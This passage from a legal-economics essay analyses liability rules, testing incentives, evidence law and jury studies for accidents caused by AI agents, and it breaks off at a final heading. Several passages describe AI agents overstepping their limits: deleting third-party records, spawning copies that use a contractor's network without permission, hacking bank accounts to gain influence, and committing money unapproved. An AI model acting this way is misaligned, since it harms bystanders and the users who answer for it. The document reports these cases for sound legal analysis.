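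Some lawyers defend the foreseeability requirement on economic grounds, reasoning that nobody can guard against an accident nobody could imagine. In his 2005 survey, Shavell considers a dog that swallows nitroglycerin at a mining site and explodes, injuring people nearby. He reports several objections to excusing the mine's owner: courts find it hard to tell which accidents were foreseeable, firms have less reason to learn about risks if ignorance protects them, and any accident looks nearly impossible when described in enough detail. He concludes that excluding damages for unlikely events leads to too little care and too much activity.

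Shavell is more sympathetic to companies when an accident is a coincidence. A falling tree once hit a speeding bus that would have been elsewhere if the driver had kept to the limit. Excusing the bus company need not encourage speeding, because a speeding bus is no more likely than a slow one to meet a falling tree. Most failures of AI agents are different because testing and supervision affect how often, for example, an agent deletes the wrong data. A judge could excuse coincidences without excusing every accident the developer didn't expect.

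### Companies with too little to lose

A company with $2 million in assets can lose at most $2 million, even if it owes $10 million. With no precautions, it expects to pay 10 percent of $2 million, or $200,000. Its total cost is $300,000 with testing and $520,000 with testing and approval. The richer company faced the same figures at *q* = 0.8. The small company therefore takes no care and deploys for $300,000 of revenue, even if the law gives it no defense.

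Such a company is partly judgment-proof. Under strict liability, testing pays for itself only if the company has more than $4 million in assets, and approval only if it has more than $7.5 million. Under negligence, full care becomes the cheapest choice once assets reach $6 million, because a company that takes full care avoids all liability. A ban on the autonomy defense is therefore likely to affect established developers more than start-ups. It may also encourage established developers to leave the riskiest deployments to customers with few assets.

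Shavell's survey describes several ways lawmakers can respond, each with drawbacks. They can hold a richer party liable if it has some control over the risk, as when a large contractor is liable for a small subcontractor, but this increases litigation, and parties spend time and money working out whose wrongs they might have to pay for. Lawmakers can require a minimum level of assets, but that excludes some small firms whose services are worth more than the harm they cause. They can also require insurance, which works best when the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and adjust the premium.

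A tax on expected harm would avoid the problem of limited assets. The small company could not pay $10 million after an accident, but it could pay an annual tax of $1 million for running the agent without precautions, $500,000 with testing, or $100,000 with testing and approval. It would choose the last option, at a total cost of $600,000 including the precautions. But a regulator would have to estimate these risks before anything went wrong, whereas a court can wait and measure the damage.

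### When developer and deployer both affect the risk

Now suppose that the developer and the deployer are separate companies. The developer decides whether to test the agent, and the deployer decides whether to require human approval. Suppose also that approval without testing would leave a 5 percent risk, because reviewers miss some of an untested agent's bad requests.

If the developer and deployer are both strictly liable and each pays half of any loss, approval saves the deployer $200,000 in expected damages when the developer tests and $250,000 when it doesn't. Approval costs $300,000, so the deployer never requires it. The developer does test, because without approval testing saves it $250,000 and costs $200,000. The clinics end up with a 5 percent risk, although spending another $300,000 on approval would prevent $400,000 of expected harm.

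Changing the parties' shares of the loss does not help, because the minimum shares needed add up to 125 percent. The deployer will pay for approval only if it bears at least 75 percent of the loss, and the developer will keep testing once approval is in place only if it bears at least 50 percent.

Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, explain that this problem depends on whether one party's effort can replace the other's. If it can, the law can make the party with the lower cost liable, and even if it picks the wrong party, the two can agree that the other will do the work. If both efforts are essential, a party that doubts the other will do its part may not do its own, and merely making them share the victim's loss leads to too little care.

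In their numerical example, the accident risk is 5 percent if either party is careless and 3 percent if both are careful, and an accident causes €1 million of harm. The rule would charge each party €400,000 after an accident, because carelessness accounts for 2 of the 5 percentage points of risk. A careless party expects to pay €20,000, which equals the extra expected harm from its carelessness. But a court would need both probabilities to set the charge, and would rarely know either of them.

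A negligence rule solves the problem more simply if courts can tell who was careful. If the developer tests and the deployer skips approval, the deployer alone is at fault and owes the full $10 million if an accident happens. The deployer therefore pays $300,000 for approval to avoid an expected cost of $500,000, and the developer likewise pays $200,000 for testing to avoid the same expected cost. Shavell's survey finds that negligence works better than strict liability here because a careless party bears the whole loss when the other is careful.

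Comparative fault preserves this incentive when customers are careful but weakens it when they are often careless, as in the password-block example. The foreseeability argument also weakens the incentive. Once that argument succeeds more than 40 percent of the time, the deployer stops requiring approval.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) examines who should be liable when the user cannot see how much the developer has invested in safety. In its model, a professional, such as a doctor, uses AI to choose between a safe and a risky treatment, and can spend resources checking whether the AI's answer rests on false information. If the doctor is liable for harm, the doctor has the right incentive to check, but the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the doctor may check less and may use the AI partly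 to shift the blame.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the user liable is worthwhile only if it leads the user to monitor the AI. The case for user liability weakens as AI improves. Suppose a risky treatment harms 30 percent of patients. In their model, about 4.5 percent of the AI's recommendations to use the treatment are wrong when the AI is 80 percent reliable, and about 1.1 percent are wrong when it is 95 percent reliable. When checking is no longer worth the effort, liability should move to the developer, who can still improve accuracy.

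In this model, improvements in the AI or in users' skill can also make outcomes worse. Better AI may discourage users from checking its output when checks are still worthwhile, and the developer may invest less in preventing errors if users are better at finding them. The model concerns advice that a professional can review before acting, so it applies to agents that need human approval before they act, but much less to agents that act before anyone can review their decisions.

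### When a company gains by giving up control

Companies choose how much control to keep over an agent, so making liability depend on control can discourage supervision, even though the rule seems fair. Suppose courts held a deployer strictly liable, but only if its staff supervised the agent. A deployer that tested its agent and had staff approve deletions would face a total cost of $600,000. One that let the agent run unsupervised would pay nothing, so adding human approval would cost it money and expose it to lawsuits. Banning the autonomy defense does not fully solve this problem if judges still treat a lack of day-to-day control as a reason to find no duty or no breach.

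In *Product liability for defective AI*, Buiten (2024) proposes matching the standard for a defect to how much control the producer and the user each have and how aware each is of the risk. This works well when the technology determines who has control, but less well when a developer can remove a monitoring feature and then say that only the user could have monitored the system. Judges can avoid this problem by asking what control the company could reasonably have kept. The English panel's final statement takes this approach by referring to the supervision a company exercised or should have exercised.

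*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses holding agents built for a particular field to a higher standard than general-purpose agents doing the same work. This can create a similar problem, because companies like OpenAI and Google might avoid building specialized agents. A hospital might then use a general assistant for a job that a medical agent would do more safely. Courts could reduce the incentive to avoid specialization by applying the same standard to any agent that a company promotes for medical work, whatever the company calls it.

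### Useful agents that companies might not deploy

Strict liability can also discourage deployments that would benefit society. With full care, the agent in the example costs society $600,000 a year. Suppose it produces benefits worth $900,000, but the company receives only $550,000 in revenue. The rest goes to customers and to competitors who copy the idea. Under strict liability, the company would lose $50,000, so it doesn't deploy the agent, and society forgoes a net gain of $300,000. Under negligence, the company pays only $500,000, so it deploys the agent.

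In the earlier example, an agent with the same revenue was not worth deploying because revenue was its only benefit. The choice between strict liability and negligence therefore depends partly on how much of an agent's value its maker captures, which courts cannot easily measure. Buiten and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability may lead to too little innovation when makers capture only part of that value, and suggest that this strengthens the case for public support. A subsidy seems a fairer way to encourage useful agents than negligence, which does so by leaving clinics to bear the loss when their records disappear.

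This argument for leniency has limits. An employer already pays for its employees' negligence, so if an agent causes fewer accidents than they do, the employer may be willing to pay more for it. The developer then captures some of the benefit of preventing those accidents.

### Making developers pay for the remaining accidents

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability. An operator whose negligence causes an accident pays for it, and a negligent victim bears the loss. If neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. The rule covers accidents in which a robot behaves badly in an unforeseen situation. In the database case, the developer could still blame the payroll company for leaving the password in the file, but it could not escape liability by showing that the agent's behavior was unpredictable.

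The model treats safety research as a durable precaution: the developer pays for it once, and every later use is safer. In simplified form, expected harm equals the amount of use times the accident risk times the loss, divided by research spending. Spending is at its best level when one more dollar would prevent one dollar of harm. If use quadruples, that level doubles, all else equal. A developer that pays for the remaining accidents will choose this level on its own, even though no court could work out how much research was reasonable.

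The rule also influences customers who know nothing about safety. An operator who takes reasonable care will not pay extra for a safer robot, because someone else bears the losses from the remaining accidents. But a manufacturer of dangerous robots expects to pay more in damages and must charge more to cover them, so safer robots are cheaper in a competitive market.

On its own, the rule would still lead operators to use their robots too much, because the manufacturer pays for the extra accidents. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers charge for each use. In the worked example, a careful deployer leaves the developer with $100,000 of expected damages. If the developer adds that amount to its annual fee, the deployer's total cost rises to $600,000, so it no longer deploys for a benefit of $550,000. Charging for use should be easier with AI agents than with many robots, since an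 agent that runs on the developer's servers is simple to meter.

Guerra and colleagues attribute to Shavell an alternative for automated vehicles in which manufacturers would pay damages to the state. They object that victims who received nothing would have little reason to sue. However, their own rule depends on the strong assumptions that courts recognize negligent operators, markets are competitive, and the manufacturer still exists when the accident happens. The model also excludes robots that operate with no human control, so it fits an agent that asks for approval better than one that works alone for days.

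Buiten and colleagues also want to shift more responsibility to producers, because AI moves control away from users. They favor strict liability where failures are rare and tend to happen together, since courts then have too little data to judge which precautions were worthwhile. Failures of AI agents often fit this description, because a flaw in one model can affect every customer who uses it. Buiten and colleagues would keep some liability for operators who choose to delegate decisions to AI, although they note that victims may struggle to prove that an operator was at fault.

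### Charging more than the harm

None of these rules works well for a disaster too large for any company to pay for. In Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy long before it covered the harm. Beyond that, the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster might be.

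In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages that would make developers pay in advance for the risk of harms too large for them to compensate. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer could pay only $10 billion. The other $90 billion would go uncompensated, an expected $90 million a year. If there is also a 1 percent chance each year of a smaller accident with the same cause, a court could add $9 billion in punitive damages to that case. The developer's expected punitive damages would then equal the missing $90 million a year, and they would come due while it could still pay. According to an event listing from Harvard College (2026), Weil's framework also includes strict liability and requires more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

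This is a clever answer to the judgment-proof problem, but it would be hard for courts to apply. They would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and a small error could change the award by billions of dollars. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $900 million instead of $9 billion.

Weil concedes that the scheme can deter large accidents only when smaller, more likely ones tend to come first. If a dangerous system caused no harm before a disaster, courts would have no earlier accident to punish. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also agreed that developers might learn to eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the large ones. Weil proposes basing the award on how closely the two are linked, so that developers pay most for accidents whose prevention would also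 reduce the catastrophic risk. That would help, but courts would also have to estimate the strength of the link.

*Product Safety in the Age of AI*, by Chen and Hua, models companies that choose how autonomous to make products such as self-driving cars. These products cause ordinary accidents and may also create an extreme risk for which full liability is impractical. In the model, making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy and benefit society, even if companies do less research as a result.

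Chen and Hua also find that a well-designed liability rule leads to the right amount of autonomy and research if the research reduces AI's risks in general. If the research specifically targets the extreme risk, they find that no liability rule achieves full efficiency. An abstract of the version of their paper in *The Economic Journal* adds that regulation limiting that risk can do better.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until Congress or agencies regulate advanced AI. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability most directly addresses the core problem, that developers impose risks on others. The formal result supports Weil's view for ordinary harm and the opposing view for extreme risk, at least when the regulator knows enough to set sensible limits.

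### Incentives for the agents themselves

All these models assume that people choose the precautions. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that human precautions will not be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision. They imagine someone in 2030 who asks an AI to speed up a home internet connection. The AI creates seventeen copies of itself, which enlist agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and no one can tell which agent made the decision.

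Arbel and colleagues want the law to connect every AI action to a responsible human ("thin identity") and to distinguish lasting AI agents with stable goals ("thick identity"), so that penalties fall on the right agent. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own but AIs run. It could own money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate. An A-corp that harmed someone would lose resources its AI managers needed for their goals, so those managers would have a reason to take precautions even if they didn't care about the law.

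In the accident model, this means the AI manager chooses *x*. The proposal is most plausible for an agent that knowingly breaks a rule to achieve its goal, because such an agent might weigh the penalty. It would have less effect on the agent in the database case, which mistook the clinic's records for unused space. Such mistakes would become rarer only if the AI manager anticipated them and paid for better checks. The proposal also conflicts with the Future of Life Institute's model bills, which would prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons.

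An A-corp could also be judgment-proof. If it had $2 million in assets and faced a possible loss of $10 million, its AI manager would make the same calculation as the small company and take no precautions. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold the human owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The owners would then have an incentive to argue that they could not have foreseen what their A-corp would do.

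## Testing and record-keeping as evidence against the firm

The accident model treats testing as a cost that reduces risk. But a test also creates a record, which a victim's lawyer can demand before trial. Suppose the developer in the database case tests its agent before release and finds that the agent sometimes uses passwords left in old files. If the developer doesn't fully fix the problem, the test report will undermine its best argument, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. A developer that never ran the test can still try that argument.

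Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, found the same conflict in the chemical industry. Someone who blames a chemical for a cancer needs research showing that it can cause such an illness, and often only the manufacturer can do that research. A manufacturer that does none is therefore usually safe from lawsuits. One that tests thoroughly may have a defense in some states, but if a jury finds the testing slightly inadequate, the results become evidence against the manufacturer. At the time, more than 80 percent of chemicals on the market had no toxicity research.

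Wagner's argument concerns diseases that appear years after exposure. The clinic's records disappear at once, so the clinic can show that something deleted them without a laboratory study. But it must also show what deleted them, and for that it may depend on the companies' logs.

### Whether to run the test

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the agent has the password flaw. If it does, bystanders' expected loss over the next year is $1 million. A test costs $50,000 and always detects the flaw. A fix costs $200,000 and prevents 90 percent of that loss. The table gives the developer's expected total cost, assuming that the developer can pay any damages and that testing for the flaw and fixing it counts as reasonable care.

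| Developer's choice | Strict liability | Negligence, courts never excuse ignorance | Negligence, courts excuse ignorance 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the test | $300,000 | $300,000 | $90,000 |
| Test and fix any flaw | $140,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Test and ignore any flaw | $350,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 |

Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it knew about the flaw, so a test report doesn't add to its liability and it runs the test. Under negligence, it tests only if courts excuse ignorance less than about 63 percent of the time. Testing and then ignoring the result is always the worst choice and might also bring punitive damages, so under negligence the developer is tempted not to test.

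The developer has even less reason to test if a jury holds the report against it after a reasonable but incomplete fix. It would then also pay for the remaining accidents, which raises the cost of testing under negligence to $140,000. It would therefore skip the test if courts excused ignorance more than about 53 percent of the time.

A rule that bars only the autonomy defense has a smaller effect. Suppose an untested developer has a 60 percent chance of winning on unforeseeability and an independent 10 percent chance of winning on the separate-actor argument. Skipping the test then costs $108,000 on average before the ban and $120,000 after it, so the ban makes testing worthwhile if testing costs $110,000, but not if it costs $140,000. The ban also weakens the position of a developer with a bad report, who could have used the separate-actor argument regardless of what it knew and must now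 rely on unforeseeability, which the report undermines.

### When liability encourages firms to learn

Economists disagree about whether liability discourages testing, largely because they make different assumptions. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes Shavell's 1992 paper, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, as finding that strict liability leads firms to acquire the right amount of information. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, including whether courts consider the decision to become informed or only the care that followed. Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can even encourage too much learning, because a firm that meets the standard escapes all liability. In the table's example, if courts never excuse ignorance, testing saves the developer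 $190,000 under negligence but saves society only $160,000.

Wagner objects that Shavell's argument for strict liability assumes victims can get the information they need from someone other than the defendant. If they can't, even a strictly liable firm can benefit from ignorance.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies a different deterrent to testing, the reaction of customers. In the model, a firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If the law requires it to publish what it learns, bad news reduces sales. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can publish good news and withhold bad news. Silence makes customers only somewhat suspicious, because a silent firm may not have tested. Firms therefore test more when disclosure is voluntary, although customers learn less from each unfavorable test.

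This is also true under negligence, because firms in the model take proper care and so owe nothing for the remaining harm, which falls on customers. Under strict liability, a duty to disclose doesn't affect testing, because customers expect full compensation and so don't care about the risk. Polinsky and Shavell add that if customers can take precautions, a strictly liable firm may want to publish even bad news to encourage them to do so.

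The model fits AI agents imperfectly. It assumes that firms choose their precautions before they learn the risk, whereas developers test agents mainly to find flaws and fix them. It also assumes that the harm falls on customers. The payroll company might keep buying an agent that endangers other people's databases, unless it expected to be liable itself. The model therefore gives little reason to fear that disclosure rules would stop developers from testing for harm to strangers, but it doesn't cover developers' fear that test results will be used as evidence against them in court.

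Courts could reduce the value of ignorance by judging products in hindsight. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, examines the incentives this creates and notes that courts often admit information learned only through the product's use, as in the asbestos litigation. Under this rule, the developer could not excuse the password flaw by saying it had not known about it at launch, so it would have more reason to test beforehand. But it would also pay for dangers that no test could have revealed, and might deploy less as a result. The rule also helps victims only if someone eventually discovers the flaw, so a developer might still avoid studying accidents after launch.

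*Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) models firms that cannot pay for all the damage they might cause. In the model, firms that think their product is riskier investigate more before launch, but still less than they should. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to investigate. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious firm may prefer insuring against an unknown risk to learning whether it is one of the dangerous firms, even if the information is free.

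### Fault for failing to test

Negligence law partly corrects the problem because liability can depend on what a company should have known. Krook notes that standards are emerging for risk analysis, outside audits, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If other developers routinely check whether their agents misuse passwords, a jury can find that a company was careless to skip the check. Krook also warns against letting developers claim that they can predict an AI's benefits but not its harms.

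Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a court can treat a firm as knowing a fact, rather than as merely careless, if it strongly suspected the fact and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes evidence that would be fairly easy to recognize, namely the firm's refusal to run a cheap test that was almost certain to give the answer. An email telling engineers not to run such a test would be very damaging in court. The doctrine is less useful when nobody thought of the test, or when it was expensive and unreliable.

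How much a good result can protect the developer depends on the size of the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that at a harm rate of 1 percent, a clean result on 520 prompts is evidence 1.4 times as strong as a single observed harm. An agent that misbehaved on 1 percent of tasks would pass 520 independent trials only about 0.5 percent of the time. But an agent that misbehaved once in 10,000 tasks would pass about 95 percent of the time, and customers who ran it a million times would still see about 100 failures. A developer that decides in advance what its test can establish will have better evidence than one that points to a clean score afterward.

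### Logs and the rules on destroyed evidence

Logs create a similar conflict, and strict liability doesn't resolve it, because the clinic still has to prove that the agent caused its loss. Suppose the developer keeps no logs, so seven in ten victims cannot prove what deleted their files. In the strict liability example, skipping the test would then cost the developer $90,000, while testing and fixing would cost $119,000, so strict liability would no longer make testing worthwhile.

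A developer that has taken care has a good reason to keep logs, which might show that the payroll company switched off approvals or that one of its employees deleted the database by hand. California's AB 316 still allows such evidence. Logs can also count against the developer. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine how a system pursues goals, predicts consequences and applies safeguards, as evidence about the people who built and used it. If a log showed that the agent had noted that the files might belong to someone else before deleting them, the clinic would ask why the developer's design let it continue.

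Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it generally has to preserve relevant evidence. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs penalties in federal court for losing electronic records. In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC et al* (2022), the federal district court in Arizona listed three conditions for penalties: the party should have preserved the information for litigation, it lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. The judge can tell jurors to assume the records were unfavorable, or decide the case against the party that lost them, only if that party meant to keep them from its opponent.

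This is more lenient than the law some federal courts applied before December 2015. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), several appeals courts had held that if a party carelessly lost evidence, jurors could infer that the evidence was unfavorable to that party. The change covers electronic records but not physical evidence, so it applies to almost all the evidence an AI agent leaves.

The rule also doesn't make companies create logs. According to the official committee note, reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 37*, the rule creates no new duty to preserve information and doesn't apply to information lost before the existing duty begins. If the developer automatically deletes logs after seven days and the clinic complains on the tenth day, the rule probably offers no remedy, though the developer risks penalties if it leaves automatic deletion running after the complaint. A company that wants few records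 can therefore choose a short retention period in advance, unless another law forbids it.

### Repairs after an accident

Suppose the developer blocks stray passwords the day after the clinic loses its records. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure like this to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without the rule, companies might delay repairs until their lawsuits ended.

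The protection has gaps. The clinic can use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that the block was feasible if the developer denies it. Many federal courts also admit the investigation that led to a repair, so the developer may have to hand over its engineers' report even though the jury cannot treat the repair as an admission. The rule covers only measures that follow the plaintiff's own injury. If the developer released the block in March and a second customer's agent destroyed a database in April, the second victim could use the March repair as evidence.

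California's state courts give manufacturers less protection. In 1974, the state's supreme court held that California's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, reasoning that a mass producer would not skip a repair and risk many more lawsuits just to keep that repair out of evidence. This reasoning is persuasive when an agent is widely used, since every day without the fix exposes the developer to new claims, but less so when a small developer expects few accidents and could go bankrupt over the first.

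### How reported incidents change what is foreseeable

A developer that monitors its agents will discover failures that its tests missed, and each one makes it harder to claim that the next was unforeseeable. Publicly reported failures at other companies have the same effect. Publishing incidents therefore weakens the incentive not to test, because a company is less protected by not knowing how its own agents fail.

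Research can have this effect before any accident occurs. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that if a model's inputs and architecture can predictably lead it to invent material, such as fake legal citations, the invention is a foreseeable engineering risk. The argument affects users as well as developers. A lawyer who files invented citations could no longer claim they were unforeseeable, and according to the paper, lawyers are likely to face the more immediate consequences.

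Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, firms resist producing information that might incriminate them and spend money discrediting public studies of the harm they cause. But withholding information may not help them much with jurors. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects jurors to treat an AI's unexpected conduct as a foreseeable sign of weak safeguards, and advises companies to document their risk controls. This is a jury consultant's prediction, but it gives companies a reason to keep evidence of their care even if they think the law favors them.

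### The "reasonable agent" standard

*Acting with AI* proposes judging developers mainly by the safeguards they build into their agents. Under its "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent must describe any high-risk action and get approval before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, commit significant money or have legal consequences. The agent must also disclose its sources and uncertainty when it gives advice, and check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal. Whoever controls the recording system must keep tamper-evident logs of instructions, actions, approvals and permissions, so that any later alteration can be detected.

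In one of its examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The log would show whether he had authorized such a payment and whether the agent had asked him first. If the agent had no spending cap or approval step, the developer or deployer might be liable. If he had knowingly given it broad authority to pay, he might share the blame.

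The standard helps with the testing dilemma because whether an agent has approval steps and logs doesn't depend on what its developer knew. A developer that omitted them could not use its lack of testing as an excuse. Courts could also check for these features more easily than they could judge a model's behavior.

The database case exposes a weakness, however. The agent mistook the clinic's records for unused space, so if it had to decide for itself which deletions were risky, it might not have asked for approval. A rule that required approval for every deletion would have caught the mistake, but people who see dozens of routine requests may approve them without reading. *Acting with AI* acknowledges that users may get used to approval requests, and that nobody has yet tested whether the standard works.

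A user can also stop the requests by switching on an autonomous mode. Under the proposal, an informed and specific choice may increase the user's share of the blame, but it doesn't excuse a design that allows legally serious actions based on a general permission. This limit matters for bystanders such as the clinic, which never agreed to autonomous mode.

The proposal also treats a user who sets only a goal somewhat like someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. This could reward the payroll company for giving vague instructions. *Acting with AI* would still let courts hold deployers liable for giving an agent dangerous tools without limits, and the payroll company is both user and deployer. Courts should give more weight to its role as deployer.

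The strictest part concerns missing logs. *Acting with AI* would let courts treat them as evidence of a defective design, assume that they were unfavorable, or make the company that controlled the logging disprove the claim. In federal court, Rule 37(e) limits the unfavorable assumption to cases where the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Treating missing logs as evidence of a defect is also difficult, because a defect normally has to cause the injury, and a missing log doesn't cause an AI to delete a database, for example. Shifting the burden of proof is the most promising option because it would remove much of the benefit of keeping no records, but judges or legislators would first have to adopt it.

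The standard's four requirements do not include testing before release. A developer could build the approval steps and keep complete logs without checking whether its agent picks up stray passwords. Courts would still need ordinary negligence or product liability law to give the developer a reason to check.

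## Experiments on blame and on care under liability

The accident model assumes that a company can estimate *q*, its chance of escaping liability, and adjusts its precautions accordingly. Researchers have tested simplified versions of both assumptions. Some asked members of the public to assign blame for invented accidents involving machines. Others paid students to play games in which safety costs money and an accident hurts another player.

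### Machines that share control with people

In five studies, Awad and Levine (2020) described a car killing a pedestrian and asked people to rate blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. When only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian, participants blamed that driver far more, whether human or machine. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

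That gap was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 participants. It was 11 points when the researchers presented the crash as a newspaper article, and under 3 points when they repeated that version with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with companies that make shared-control cars, and suggest federal safety rules instead. The last result makes this less worrying, because such a small gap would rarely decide a case.

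The ratings for fully automated cars weigh against the autonomy defense. Participants rated the car or its maker at 76 when there was no human driver. The rating fell to 60 when a human was supposed to monitor the machine, and to 49 when the machine was supposed to monitor a human. Participants also gave similar ratings to the car and to the company behind it, so people who blamed the machine don't seem to have excused its maker. A carmaker would do better to point to a human who should have stepped in, as Tesla did in *Benavides*, than to argue that the car acted alone.

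Physicians who use AI make the final decision, and the AI's advice can affect how jurors judge them. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) surveyed 2,000 US adults about a physician whose decision had harmed a patient. Each participant read one of four versions of the case, in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, accepting a recommendation of standard care reduced physicians' risk of liability, but rejecting a recommendation of nonstandard care gave no similar protection.

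In 2026, researchers from Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall gave mock jurors a hypothetical malpractice case about a radiologist. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the jurors' view of liability depended on how the AI fit into the radiologist's workflow. AJMC (2026) adds that jurors considered a radiologist more liable for missing a finding after contradicting an AI than for missing it without AI. Jurors might judge a payroll employee similarly for approving a deletion after an AI agent warned that the files might belong to someone else. These studies don't test what jurors think when an AI acts without anyone's approval.

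### Machines that choose their own methods

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants recruited online about an AI that hacked bank accounts, and varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, the user ordered the hacking. In another, the user only asked the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack. In a third, the AI also chose the goal of making money, because it wanted to gain influence.

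On a scale of 0 to 100, average blame for the user fell from 87 in the first version to 50 in the second, while blame for the AI rose from 47 to 74. Letting the AI also choose its own goal barely changed these ratings. Users can therefore receive less blame when an AI acts independently, but most of the reduction comes once they stop specifying the method.

Another of their experiments, with about 160 participants, added a developer to the first two versions. Average blame for the developer was 78 when the user ordered the hacking and 82 when the AI chose it, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that an AI's independence does little to reduce blame for its developer, but the developer's conduct also differed between the versions and could have affected the ratings. In the first version, the developer discovered in testing that the AI could attack banks and released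 it anyway, while in the second the developer never ran the tests.

That flaw makes the result useful for a different question, whether a developer can protect itself by not testing. Participants rated the untested harm as less foreseeable to the developer (62 instead of 81), yet they blamed the developer about as much. The story made this judgment easier by stating that the tests could have revealed the problem, which the developer would dispute in a real case.

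Blame for the user also depended on how the researchers described the technology. When they described the AI that chose to hack as a language model that planned the attack and a separate tool that carried it out, average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28. A lawyer for the payroll company might get a similar effect by describing each component of the agent separately.

### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

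In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) let people assign fault to the AI and then took that option away. They recruited 199 Americans online, taught them simple tests for carelessness, causation and foreseeability, and gave each person two of four stories. In one story, which resembles the database case, an AI deletes business data from a shared server. However, the victim managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels, so he was easier to blame than the clinic.

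Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company supplying the AI, and the AI. Of the 190 who passed an attention check for both stories, 69 (36 percent) blamed the AI in at least one. One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the data without checking with anyone. If a court divided the fault that way, the clinic could not recover $65,000 of its $100,000 loss. Participants who saw more of a mind in the chatbots they used were, at most, slightly more likely to blame the AI.

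The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of its share. Some of this was rescaling, since the remaining parties' percentages rise when one party drops out. But in 26 answers, the victim's or the user's share rose by more than rescaling would explain.

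Three participants who began with the same allocation of fault changed it in different ways. They had first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 percent to the supplier, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. After the AI was removed, they assigned the supplier 55, 47 and 30 percent. If each defendant pays only its own share of a $100,000 loss, the supplier owes $55,000, $47,000 or $30,000. Under the third participant's allocation, the supplier owes $10,000 less than it did before the AI was removed.

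A ban like California's might therefore not shift all of the AI's share of the blame to the companies responsible for the AI. But the study had no comparison group that simply answered twice, so some people may have changed their answers just because they were asked again.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that were careless with generative AI. A victim could then collect all the damages from any liable defendant, which helps if the user has no money but not if jurors shift the blame to the victim. One objection is that jurors might invent fault to make a rich company pay. To test this, the researchers taught some participants rules under which a small change in fault greatly changes the payout. Only 10 of 258 answers from these participants crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group.

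### How often the defense might persuade a jury

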